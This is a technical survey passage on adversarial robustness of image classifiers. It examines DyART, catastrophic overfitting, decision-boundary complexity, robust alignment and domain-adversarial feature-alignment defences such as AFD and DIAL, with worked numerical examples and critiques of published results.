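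Xu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), adds a penalty of exp(−αR)/α to the ordinary loss for every image whose margin R is below a cut-off. The penalty is steepest at the smallest margins, so training puts the most weight on enlarging those. As *Does simple trump complex?* points out, the penalty applies only to correctly classified images, so DyART needs a few epochs of natural training first. To save computation, DyART measures R to a slightly closer "soft" boundary that combines all the other classes into one smooth function. With ten classes and Xu and colleagues' settings, the correct class's logit exceeds the highest other logit by at most 0.44 on this soft boundary.

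When DyART and standard adversarial training started from the same naturally trained network and used the same batch, 15.3% of images with margins under 4/255 lost margin with DyART, compared with 29.2% with standard adversarial training. The difference in robust accuracy was smaller. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet reached 54.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 with DyART and 53.20% with standard adversarial training, while clean accuracy was almost the same.

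The gain may also have little to do with protecting the smallest margins. With the CIFAR-10 settings of α = 3 and a cut-off of 16/255, an image at the boundary counts only 1.2 times as much as one at the cut-off. A method that mainly helped the most vulnerable images should gain most at small perturbation budgets, but DyART's lead over standard adversarial training was 0.1 percentage points at 2/255 and 4.7 at 16/255. A simpler explanation is that DyART keeps enlarging margins up to 16/255, while the standard method trained on perturbations of at most 8/255.

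### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on a single signed gradient step takes much less computation than training on PGD and can give similar robustness, but it sometimes fails abruptly. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) describes this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in networks whose accuracy under PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs while their accuracy under the single-step attack rises to 100%.

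They trace it to the length of the training perturbations. A single-step attack always moves the input the full distance ε, so the network trains only on the end point of the step, not on the points along the way. It can lower its loss by classifying the end point correctly even if the boundary crosses the path twice before that point.

For example, suppose that at a distance of t/255 along the attack direction,

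F(t) = (t − 3)(t − 6)/18

F is 1 at the image and 0.56 after a step of 8/255, so the network classifies both points correctly and the single-step attack fails. But F is negative between t = 3 and t = 6. PGD with steps of 2/255 succeeds on its second step, at t = 4, where F is −0.11. DeepFool moves to t = 2, then 2.8, and converges on the crossing at t = 3. The margin is therefore at most 3/255, although it appears to exceed 8/255 when judged by accuracy under the training attack.

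A wide gap between single-step and multi-step accuracy is therefore a warning sign. A more specific test is to shorten the single step gradually and plot the accuracy at each length. If each image crosses the boundary only once along its attack direction, accuracy can only fall as the step gets longer. If accuracy falls and then recovers near ε, the boundary has folded so that some steps cross it and then cross back before they end.

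To fix this, Kim and colleagues check several points along the step and train on the nearest one that fools the network. In the example, checking 2, 4, 6 and 8 would find the error at 4. These checks require extra predictions but no extra gradients with respect to the image. The method can still miss a narrow fold, such as one between 4.5 and 5.5, and it checks only one direction per image.

### A network whose measured distance shrank

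Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024), in *Not So Robust after All*, report that training against ℓ∞ attacks can bring a model's representations closer to its decision boundary. They used DeepFool to measure the mean ℓ2 distance from CIFAR-10 images to the boundary:

| Network | Natural training | ℓ2 adversarial training | ℓ∞ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 1.37 | 1.18 |

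Only the ResNet-18 result supports the conclusion, since the distance in the ResNet-50 grew about sevenfold. The two networks were also trained differently, the ResNet-50 against 20 steps of PGD and the ResNet-18 against only five. Garaev and colleagues write about representations, but DeepFool measures distances in input space, so the table gives no direct evidence about features.

The ResNet-18 result is hard to reconcile with the same network's accuracy under attack. After ℓ∞ training, it classified 55% of the images correctly under ℓ2 PGD, compared with 27% for the naturally trained network. If the budget was 0.25, as in several of Garaev and colleagues' other tests, and the boundary was more than 0.25 away from those 55%, the mean distance would be at least 0.14. Either PGD missed nearby boundary points or the distance measurement was wrong. Garaev and colleagues question whether the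 DeepFool measurement is reliable.

Other figures suggest that PGD may have missed some adversarial examples. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 had 94% clean accuracy, far above the 83% that Wang and colleagues got with the same architecture. Its accuracy was 89% under a single-step attack and 57% under PGD. If both attacks had the same budget, a folded boundary could produce this gap. The gap was only about four points in the network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned on DeepFool examples. Running several minimum-norm attacks on the ResNet-18 would show whether its boundary moved closer.

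### Flatter near the images but more complex overall

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary around images. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, conclude that robust networks have more complex boundaries than ordinary ones. These results can both be true because flattening reduces local curvature, whereas Kienitz and colleagues define complexity as the number of linear segments in the whole boundary.

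They derive a perturbation size beyond which a robust boundary needs more segments than an accurate one:

1. Take a training image and its n nearest neighbours from another class, where n is the number of input dimensions. Unless the points are specially arranged, one hyperplane can separate the image from all of these neighbours.
2. Find the nearest point to the image in the neighbours' convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the neighbours. Call the distance to it r′.
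3. A perturbation of size r′ can move the image into the hull. No hyperplane can separate a point in the hull from the points that span it, so if the perturbed image keeps its label, the boundary needs at least two pieces there.
4. The smallest r′ in the dataset is the threshold, R*.

In ℓ2, R* is 0.578 for CIFAR-10 and 0.255 for SVHN. Kienitz and colleagues assume that what holds in one neighbourhood also holds for the whole boundary. This might not be true, because an extra piece in one place need not increase the total if the boundary already bends there for other reasons. They consider the assumption reasonable because networks tend to build connected regions for each class.

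A small example shows how a boundary can become flatter near the data and more complex overall. Two dogs are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a cat is at (0, 0.3). The dogs' convex hull is the line segment between them, so r′ is 0.3. The horizontal line y = 0.15 classifies all three correctly, but a perturbation of 0.3 can move the cat to (0, 0), between the dogs, where no straight line can separate it from both.

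Suppose a naturally trained network has learned the arc y = 0.25 − 0.2x², which also classifies all three correctly. The dogs' region bulges towards the cat, like the bulges Paiton and colleagues found in naturally trained networks. The boundary with the largest margin is a wedge around the cat, y = (2|x| − 0.91)/0.6. Each side lies halfway between the cat and one dog, and the sides meet at (0, −1.52). The table compares the two boundaries between x = −1 and x = 1.

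| | Arc | Wedge |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the cat | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Curvature at the point nearest the cat | −0.4 | 0 |
| Straight pieces needed to follow it to within 0.1 | 1 | 2 |

The wedge is flatter where it passes closest to the animals, but it has more pieces. Its sharp corner is 1.82 from every animal, so measuring curvature only near the data would miss it.

A boundary can therefore be locally flat and globally complex, but this doesn't establish that boundaries in real networks are both. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature in networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is below the R* of 0.578 for CIFAR-10, so the derivation doesn't imply that those networks' boundaries have more segments. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 does exceed R*, because changing 340 of an image's 3,072 colour values by that amount moves the image by more than 0.578 in ℓ2.

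Kienitz and colleagues' evidence from trained networks is also indirect, since they did not count segments. They took 13 published robust networks and retrained the same architectures without a defence. They tested both versions on 132 hull points from CIFAR-10, chosen because each lies unusually close to a training image. In the four pairs of networks they describe in detail, the robust networks gave 79 to 94% of the hull points the same class as the nearby image, compared with 50 to 62% for the retrained networks. They infer that the robust boundaries bend around more of these points.

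That inference holds at a given point only if the network also correctly classifies the neighbours that span the hull. A network could give the hull point the image's class because it misclassifies one of those neighbours, and robust networks generally make more errors on clean images. The points are also very rare, at 132 out of 450,000 combinations of an image and another class, and the rest of the boundary could have become simpler at the same time. Paiton and colleagues found some flattening between pairs of test images, away from the immediate surroundings of any one image, which is mild evidence against many new bends there. A more direct test would measure curvature and count segments along the same long paths for one pair of networks.

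Most of the hull points look like blurred images with no recognisable object. A budget above R* can therefore force a network to give confident labels to images that have no clear class, which is a form of label noise. When Kienitz and colleagues added over 26,000 critical points to the CIFAR-10 training set with the labels of the original images, test accuracy fell, but accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 52.1% to 60.0%. Adding only the 132 closest points made no measurable difference, so the problem can begin at R* but becomes serious only at larger budgets.

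### Images near the boundary and robust alignment

Wang and colleagues also attribute the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to complicated boundaries, and suspect that training images already close to the boundary make it complicated. Among earlier methods, DyART prioritizes these images, while HAT, according to Wang and colleagues, trains on them less aggressively.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of these images by adversarially training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. During training, they reduced the perturbations to 0.8/255 or to zero for correctly classified images that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make the network misclassify. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and the small perturbations improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations of the other images instead made the network much less robust.

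This result may be partly due to how robust accuracy is measured. Raising an image's margin from 0.5/255 to 4/255 is a large improvement, but it doesn't change robust accuracy at 8/255. A robustness–perturbation curve would show whether full perturbations had made these images more robust at smaller budgets.

Wang and colleagues explain the result differently. They argue that strong perturbations of images near the boundary act as noise, and that forcing a network to represent an image and its perturbed version alike creates a mismatch between input space and feature space. They propose that the prediction should stay the same but the features should change in step with the input. If h is the output of any layer and Δ is the adversarial perturbation, their target, robust alignment, is

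h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ(h(x + Δ) − h(x)) for every μ between 0 and 1

Half of the perturbation should produce half of the change in features. This condition would also rule out the fold in catastrophic overfitting. Because the logits are linear in the features, the difference between any two logits would change linearly from x to x + Δ. If the correct class had the largest logit at both ends, it would have the largest logit everywhere in between. But the condition does not determine the distance to the boundary, and it applies only along the line between the image and one adversarial example.

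No practical training method can impose the condition exactly. Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT) approximates it with an extra loss term, alongside the weaker perturbations for images near the boundary. RAAT makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping, finds an adversarial example for each copy and blends the two. The loss term penalises any difference between the network's prediction on this blend and its predictions on the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions. Wang and colleagues derive that, for small perturbations, the term penalises second and higher derivatives of the network's output, so it should make the output closer to linear around the images.

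RAAT improved both accuracies slightly over standard adversarial training. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%, averaged over three runs. Compared with Cons-AT, an earlier method that also trains on pairs of altered copies, the gains were only about 0.3 and 0.2 points, no larger than the variation between runs. Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger existing defence, raised AutoAttack accuracy on a similar network from 50.72% to 51.65% and clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76%. Wang and colleagues illustrated the simpler boundary with sketches but did not measure its curvature or its distance from the images, so the gains could also come from the averaging effect of training on blended images.

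## Training a discriminator to align natural and adversarial features

TRADES and robust alignment compare a network's responses to an image and to a perturbed copy of it. Domain-adversarial alignment instead uses a domain discriminator to compare the whole distribution of natural features with that of perturbed features.

### Gradient reversal

In domain adaptation, for which Ganin and Lempitsky developed the technique, a classifier has labelled examples from one domain, the source, but only unlabelled examples from the domain where it will have to work, the target. Let L_D be the discriminator's loss, which is low when it tells the domains apart well. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, training adjusts the three parts of the system in different ways:

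- The label classifier's weights change to lower the label loss on source examples.
- The discriminator's weights change to lower L_D.
- The feature extractor's weights change to lower the label loss and raise L_D, with a constant r as the weight on the second part.

The solution is a saddle point because the discriminator is trained to lower L_D and the feature extractor to raise it. Standard training software minimizes a single loss, so Ganin and Lempitsky insert a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator. This layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −r on the backward pass. One ordinary training step then improves the discriminator and also changes the features to make its task harder. Raising r increases the discriminator's influence on the features but doesn't make the discriminator learn faster.

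Early in training the discriminator has learned little, so its gradient is mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raise r from 0 towards 1 using the rule r = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. r reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. They did not tune the rule, but it is still used, for example in *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026).

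The defence treats natural images as the source domain and adversarial examples as the target domain. Bashivan and colleagues point out that this differs from ordinary domain adaptation in two ways. The target labels are known, because perturbing an image doesn't change its correct label, and the target distribution keeps changing, because the attacks are always made against the current network. Each perturbed image also has a natural counterpart, so a defence can compare the two directly, as TRADES does, and doesn't strictly need a discriminator.

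### A bound on the error under attack

The theoretical case for alignment rests on a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier h with two classes, let e_S(h) and e_T(h) be its error rates on the source and the target. Then

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½d + C

Here C is the joint error, the smallest total error on both domains that any single classifier of the same type can achieve. The divergence d, written in full as the HΔH-divergence, compares how often two classifiers of this type disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. It is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of such classifiers.

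The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves the joint error.

1. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So e_T(h) is at most e_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*).

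Adding these up gives the bound, since e_S(h*) + e_T(h*) = C.

A discriminator can estimate d. If the best discriminator has accuracy a on equal numbers of source and target features, then ½d is at most 2a − 1, provided that the discriminator can represent every region on which two label classifiers disagree. This term is zero at 50% accuracy, while at 75% the bound allows the error under attack to exceed the natural error by up to 50 percentage points plus C. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) uses the same quantity in the form 2(1 − 2 × error), called the proxy A-distance, to approximate a simpler divergence.

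The proviso matters because the region where two label classifiers disagree has a more complicated shape than the region of a single class. Suppose there is one feature, the label classifiers are thresholds, all natural features are at 0, and the perturbed features are half at −1 and half at 1. A discriminator with one threshold is at most 75% accurate. But two threshold classifiers disagree on an interval, and a discriminator that can represent the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is 100% accurate. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest that a discriminator could contain two copies of the label classifier, followed by layers that detect disagreement. Most designs just use several layers.

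Bashivan and colleagues argue that this theory gives alignment an advantage over adversarial training. An attack finds only some of the adversarial examples, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the true adversarial error, whereas their method minimises an upper bound. But the target distribution in the bound contains only the examples that the training attack found, so the bound limits the error under that attack and not under a stronger one. A trained discriminator is also usually worse than the best possible one, so it underestimates a term meant to be an upper bound.

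Ben-David and colleagues' bound motivates alignment but doesn't guarantee robustness. With a finite sample, the bound has a further term. For a linear classifier on 512 features, with 50,000 natural and 50,000 perturbed images, this term alone is about 1.9, which is already more than the maximum possible error rate of 1. The joint error C can also change during training, because it depends on the features. If the feature extractor placed perturbed cats among natural dogs and perturbed dogs among natural cats, d could be near zero while C was near 1.

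Bashivan and colleagues tested the link between divergence and error on CIFAR-10. They used the discriminator they had trained on PGD examples with a budget of 0.031 to estimate d for seven kinds of attack at various strengths. The estimate rose with the gap between adversarial and natural error, even for attacks absent from training. This is consistent with the bound, but stronger perturbations would probably increase both quantities anyway. The seven attacks did not include AutoAttack, which reduced this defence's lead to about one percentage point.

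### Where the discriminator's boundary lies

Let p(z) and q(z) be the densities of natural and perturbed features at a point z in feature space. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, derived the best discriminator for image generators, which they trained against a discriminator in a similar way. With equal numbers of both kinds and the usual cross-entropy loss, the best estimate of the probability that a feature is natural is

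D(z) = p(z) / (p(z) + q(z))

This equals one half where p(z) = q(z), so the discriminator's boundary is the set of points where the two densities are equal. Where neither kind of feature occurs, the loss doesn't constrain D, so the position of the boundary there has no meaning.

For example, suppose each feature is a single number, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean 0 for natural inputs or mean m > 0 for perturbed ones. The two densities are equal at m/2, so the discriminator classifies features below m/2 as natural. Its accuracy on natural features is therefore Φ(m/2), where Φ is the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. By symmetry, its accuracy on perturbed features is the same.

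| Distance m between the means | Boundary | Accuracy | Bound on ½d | D at the centre of the perturbed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 0.38 | 0.378 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52% | 0.04 | 0.499 |
| 0 | undefined | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |

As m shrinks, the boundary still has an exact position, but D changes less and less across it. At m = 0, D is one half everywhere, so every point meets the condition for the boundary and there is no separating surface. For a related loss, *Robust GANs against Dishonest Adversaries* (2018) proves that the best discriminator may take any value between 0 and 1 wherever the densities are equal.

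The boundary of a discriminator fitted to data becomes unreliable well before alignment is complete. Suppose there are 512 features, all Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the natural and adversarial distributions differ only by a shift of m in the first feature. The correct boundary is perpendicular to that feature's axis. A linear discriminator fitted by logistic regression to 50,000 examples from each distribution would typically be tilted from the correct boundary by about 9° for m = 1 and about 55° for m = 0.1. In the second case, most of the boundary's direction comes from sampling noise, and a new sample would give a different boundary. A picture of the discriminator's boundary after successful alignment may therefore show mainly noise from one training run.

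### Four designs

Four defences apply these ideas. *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced ATDA, which aligns the natural and adversarial distributions without a discriminator. *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* uses a discriminator in its defence, CADA, and Bashivan and colleagues use one in theirs, AFD. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (Levi, Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) introduced DIAL, which adds gradient reversal to adversarial training.

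To put their losses in one notation, let x be a natural image with label y, x′ its perturbed version, and z and z′ their features. The classification loss on an image is ℓ, and KL is the divergence between the network's outputs on x′ and x, as in TRADES. The discriminator's raw score is s, which is higher for features that look natural, and S(u) = ln(1 + eᵘ). The discriminator's cross-entropy loss is then

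L_D = S(−s(z)) + S(s(z′))

| Method | Loss for the feature extractor and classifier | Loss for the discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | ℓ(x) + β KL | none |
| ATDA | ℓ(x) + ℓ(x′) + λ (covariance gap + mean gap + margin loss) | none |
| CADA | ℓ(x) + λ₁ ℓ_c(x′) + λ₂ [s(z)² + (s(z′) − 1)²] | λ₁ ℓ_c(x′) + λ₂ [(s(z) − 1)² + s(z′)²] |
| AFD | ℓ(x), then separately S(−s(z′, y)) | S(−s(z, y)) + S(s(z′, y)) |
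| DIAL, cross-entropy version | ℓ(x) + β ℓ(x′) − r L_D | L_D |
| DIAL, KL version | ℓ(x) + β KL − r L_D | L_D |

**ATDA** addresses a weakness of training on single-step attacks, where the network is never trained on the smaller perturbations inside the ball. Song and colleagues treat the single-step examples as a small sample from a larger adversarial domain. In each batch, they compute the mean and covariance matrix of the logits separately for the natural and perturbed images, and penalise the sum of absolute differences between the two sets of statistics. These statistics are computed without labels, so Song and colleagues add a margin loss that pulls each logit vector towards a running centre for its own class and away from the centres of other classes.

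Matching means and covariances aligns two distributions if both are Gaussian, as Song and colleagues assume, but not in general. Suppose half the natural values are at −1 and half at 1, while three-quarters of the perturbed values are at 0, an eighth at −2 and an eighth at 2. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so ATDA's penalty is zero, but they share no values, so a flexible discriminator could separate them perfectly. ATDA does have the advantage of not training a second network, which could learn too slowly or too quickly relative to the first.

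**CADA** has a four-layer discriminator with a squared loss in place of cross-entropy. The best discriminator under this loss is again p/(p + q), so its boundary, at s = ½, is also where the densities are equal. To train the feature extractor, CADA switches the domain labels, so that the loss falls when perturbed features score as natural and natural ones as perturbed. (The paper's text has the feature extractor minimising the original squared loss and the discriminator maximising it, which is the wrong way round. A discriminator that maximised it would learn to be as wrong as possible.)

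The discriminator has a second output that predicts the class of each perturbed image, with loss ℓ_c, so that alignment doesn't mix the classes. The gradient of ℓ_c also reaches the feature extractor, which therefore learns from labelled adversarial examples. The paper still describes CADA as a defence that does not directly apply adversarial training, because the main classifier's last layer is trained with labels for clean images only.

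**AFD** generates PGD examples for each batch and then makes three separate updates:

1. It updates the feature extractor and the last layer to lower the classification loss on natural images.
2. It updates the discriminator to separate natural from perturbed features.
3. It updates the feature extractor alone, so that the discriminator scores perturbed features as more natural.

The third update moves only the perturbed features towards the natural ones, whereas gradient reversal also moves natural features towards the perturbed ones. AFD's discriminator uses the label of a perturbed image, though the classifier never trains on that label directly. The discriminator adds to its score the dot product of a learned vector for that class and its own hidden representation. The features of a perturbed cat image therefore have to resemble those of natural cat images, not just those of natural images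 in general. Generating the attacks takes most of the training time in AFD, adversarial training and TRADES, so an epoch of AFD on CIFAR-10 took only 31% longer than one of adversarial training and 4% longer than one of TRADES.

DIAL keeps an adversarial classification loss and adds a discriminator behind a gradient reversal layer. The discriminator doesn't use class labels, so it aligns natural and adversarial features over all classes together, and the classification losses have to keep the classes apart. Setting r = 0 removes the discriminator's influence, and the KL version then becomes exactly TRADES. One can therefore train the same network with and without alignment and measure how the class boundary differs. The comparison is less clean for the cross-entropy version. Levi and colleagues say it reduces to standard adversarial training, but with r = 0 it still trains on both natural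 and perturbed images, whereas the loss of Mądry and colleagues includes only perturbed ones.

DIAL's published pseudocode takes one descent step for all the weights on a loss that contains −r L_D. Without a reversal layer, that step would also train the discriminator to raise its own loss. The discriminator would then learn to swap the labels, while the feature extractor would learn to make natural and perturbed features easier to separate. The correct version adds L_D with a plus sign and places the reversal layer in front of the discriminator.

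### Which design choices matter

The form of the alignment loss determines how large a gradient the features receive when the discriminator easily separates natural from perturbed ones. Suppose a perturbed feature has a score of −5, so the discriminator gives it a 0.7% probability of being natural. With gradient reversal and cross-entropy, the loss changes by only 0.0067 per unit of score. With AFD's loss, S(−s), it changes by 0.993, about 148 times as much. The two slopes are equal at a score of 0. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended the second kind of loss because its gradient stays large when the discriminator is confidently correct. Ganin and Lempitsky tried the equivalent change, switching the domain labels, and found no significant improvement on their tasks, so the weak gradient is not always a problem in practice.

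Bashivan and colleagues also trained a version of AFD with the loss from Wasserstein GANs, a type of image generator. In the standard form of this loss, the discriminator maximises the difference between the average scores of natural and perturbed features, and the feature extractor raises the average score of perturbed features. The loss has a constant slope with respect to the score, so that slope can't vanish. On CIFAR-10, this version was 15.0 percentage points more accurate than the cross-entropy version under PGD, but only 2.9 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

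With the Wasserstein loss, the place where the discriminator's score is zero is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. In the Gaussian example, the best discriminator with a slope of at most 1 has the score c − z for any constant c, which is zero at z = c. To draw or measure a boundary, a researcher first has to choose a threshold, such as the one that gives the highest accuracy on held-out features.

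A Wasserstein discriminator needs a limit on its slope, or it could improve its loss indefinitely by scaling up its scores. Bashivan and colleagues use spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value so that no layer can stretch distances. They used it in both versions of AFD, so comparing the two doesn't show how much it contributes. Once the slope is limited, the network could reduce the difference in scores by shrinking all the features, which would look like better alignment. It could keep the class boundary in the same place by enlarging the last layer's weights to match. AFD normalises the features before they reach either classifier, which should prevent this.

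On MNIST, Bashivan and colleagues found that deeper discriminators, and ones that took the class label as input, gave higher robust accuracy. They also tried an MNIST network with no discriminator, instead penalising the distance between the features of each image and those of its perturbed copy. It reached about 80% robust accuracy and withstood unfamiliar attacks less well. This is weak evidence against direct matching in general, because they tested only one penalty on one easy dataset.

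The best reversal strength, r, varies between tasks. Levi and colleagues set r to 4 for the KL version of DIAL on CIFAR-10, to 2 for the cross-entropy version and to 0.1 on MNIST, in each case raising it gradually from a small value. How strongly the features are changed also depends on the size of the discriminator's gradient. Two networks trained with the same r may therefore differ greatly in alignment, so it is better to measure alignment directly.

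### How instability shows

Alignment can overshoot because the discriminator and the feature extractor respond to each other. Suppose all natural features are at 0, all perturbed features are at m, and a Wasserstein discriminator has the score s(z) = −wz, with no limit on w. With a step size of 0.1, each training step adds 0.1m to w and subtracts 0.1w from m. Starting from m = 1 and w = 0, the features line up after about 16 steps. But w is then close to its largest value, so the next steps push the perturbed features past the natural ones. After a full cycle of 63 steps, the perturbed features are 1.37 from the natural ones, farther than at the start.

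This calculation updates both parts at once, as gradient reversal does. If we update the discriminator first and then update the feature extractor using the discriminator's new weights, as in AFD, the features still cycle but the cycles don't keep growing. A penalty on w makes the cycles die out. Real networks also have classification losses and many other influences, and one-step reversal often works well. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), which trains two label classifiers against a feature extractor, reports that reversal did as well as alternating updates in a test on labelling the parts of street scenes.

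A single reading of discriminator accuracy during training is therefore hard to interpret. Accuracy that swings up and down suggests cycling. If it stays near 100% while the features barely change, the gradient has probably vanished. If it is near 50%, the distributions may match, but the discriminator may also be too small or not updated enough to track the changing features. In the example above, the features coincide briefly at about step 16, although training is far from settled.

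Another failure is collapse, in which the feature extractor gives many different inputs nearly the same features. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that this can happen when a generator trains for too long without enough updates to the discriminator. Features that vary in only a few dimensions have not necessarily collapsed. Nine principal components explained over 99% of the variance in AFD's features on CIFAR-10, but the centres of ten classes can span at most nine dimensions, so a good classifier could have such features too. Comparing the variation within each class before and after alignment would be more informative.

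The loss on adversarial examples can also rise early in training even as accuracy improves. When CADA's discriminator was trained on MNIST without its class output, the test loss on PGD examples rose quickly at first and then fell, while accuracy on the same examples rose throughout. The network was making fewer mistakes but was probably more confident in some of them.

To measure alignment after training, one can freeze the feature extractor and train a new discriminator from scratch. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues do this for their proxy distance, training a linear classifier or a small network on one part of the data and measuring its error on the rest. When testing a defence, the perturbed images should come from a new attack on the final network. A separate test within each class would show whether, for example, the features of perturbed cat images resemble those of natural cat images.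 Levi and colleagues instead compared the means and standard deviations of 30 randomly chosen features in DIAL and found almost no difference between natural and perturbed images. This is a weaker test, because two distributions can have the same means and standard deviations and still be easy to separate.

### Later designs

*Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) keeps the discriminator but aligns only part of the features. It splits an image's features into three parts, labelled robust, non-robust and domain-specific. Training makes the robust and non-robust parts hard for the discriminator to classify as clean or adversarial, and the domain-specific part easy. The discriminator's boundary therefore remains meaningful for the domain-specific part, where the clean and adversarial densities stay far apart, and it separated clean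 images from adversarial ones almost perfectly. The method uses the discriminator as a detector and sends images that look clean to a naturally trained classifier, which preserves clean accuracy. But an attacker who knows about the detector can try to cross its boundary as well, so the defence's robustness also depends on the distance to that boundary.

More recent papers often combine an attack with a change of dataset. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) starts with a malware detector that uses a discriminator's negated loss to measure the divergence between two sets of programs, then hardens it with PGD perturbations, among other methods. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to align clean source images with unlabeled, perturbed target images. *TAROT* (2025) starts with a feature extractor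 that is already robust and uses an auxiliary classification head trained against the rest of the network. A discriminator that separates clean source features from perturbed target features may be detecting the perturbation, the change of dataset, or both, so we can't tell from its accuracy alone which difference remains.

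## Testing whether feature alignment moved the class boundary

In the AFD paper, Bashivan and colleagues use a drawing to compare how adversarial training, TRADES and AFD learn. Dashed red lines show the class boundaries, and dotted black lines show the discriminator boundaries. In their account, adversarial training pushes apart the representations of adversarial examples from different classes, TRADES encourages an image and its perturbed copy to have matching representations, and AFD makes natural and perturbed inputs of the same class indistinguishable to the discriminator.

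The drawing is a schematic. Bashivan and colleagues give no procedure for computing its lines from a trained network, so the drawing can't show how far a boundary moved. It also shows the boundary in feature space, whereas robustness depends on the boundary in input space.

Because AFD trains against a discriminator instead of lowering the loss on particular adversarial examples, Bashivan and colleagues expect that it may protect against any perturbation that the same discriminator could classify correctly.

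### A class swap can defeat the discriminator

Suppose the feature extractor in the two-feature example keeps only the second feature. The natural members of the two classes then have means of 0.1 and −0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a class boundary at 0 is 97.7% accurate. An attack with ε = 0.2 moves every member of the first class down by 0.2 and every member of the second class up by 0.2. This swaps the two class means, so accuracy drops to 2.3%.

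A pooled discriminator must distinguish natural features from perturbed ones without the class label. Half the features lie around 0.1 and half around −0.1 both before and after the attack, so no pooled discriminator can exceed 50% accuracy. The alignment is therefore perfect by this test, even though the classifier gets almost everything wrong.

A class-conditional discriminator distinguishes natural members of the first class, around 0.1, from perturbed members of the same class, around −0.1. Its best boundary is halfway between them, at 0, and is 97.7% accurate. The discriminator's boundary for the first class is at 0.1 − ε/2, so it coincides with the class boundary here only because the budget ε is 0.2.

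A weaker attack is easier for the pooled discriminator to detect. At ε = 0.1, the perturbed features of both classes cluster around 0, where natural features are rare. The classifier is then 50% accurate, and the best pooled discriminator is 78% accurate. Doubling ε to 0.2 reduces the classifier's accuracy much further, and the discriminator can no longer distinguish perturbed features from natural ones.

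The table compares a feature extractor that keeps only the second feature with one that keeps only the first, under an attack with ε = 0.2.

| Feature kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best pooled discriminator | Best class-conditional discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 97.7% | 2.3% | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| First | 84.1% | 78.8% | 53.4% | 54.0% |

Training that minimized only the natural error and the pooled discriminator's accuracy would lead to the second feature, because both are lower for it. If the discriminator is also given class labels, the first feature aligns better.

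The four defences in the previous section are less exposed to a swap, because AFD's discriminator uses class labels, and ATDA, CADA and DIAL each have a loss that would rise if perturbed images changed class. Even when a swap is possible, it may not happen. When Bashivan and colleagues removed the class label from AFD's discriminator on MNIST, accuracy under PGD fell from 97.03% to 90.73%, a much smaller drop than a swap would cause.

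### The joint error depends on the features

Ben-David and colleagues' bound accounts for a swap in the term C, the joint error of the best single classifier on natural and perturbed features. When the classes swap places, a prediction at any point is as likely to be right for natural features as it is to be wrong for perturbed ones. The two errors therefore sum to 1 for every classifier, so C is 1. The bound on the error under attack is then 2.3% + 0 + 100%, which doesn't restrict the error because it exceeds 100%.

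If the feature extractor had kept both features, C would have been about 0.32 despite the same shift in the second feature, because a classifier that uses only the first feature misclassifies 15.9% of each domain. Dropping the first feature reduced the pooled divergence to zero but raised C to 1.

This term can change during training because AFD changes the features. Bashivan and colleagues call it constant with respect to the classifier, which is correct for fixed features. Levi and colleagues similarly describe a trade-off term in their own bound as independent of what the algorithm learns. That holds for fixed input distributions, but alignment changes the feature distributions.

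*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment causes all the error. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 below 1½. A classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either domain, so C = 0.

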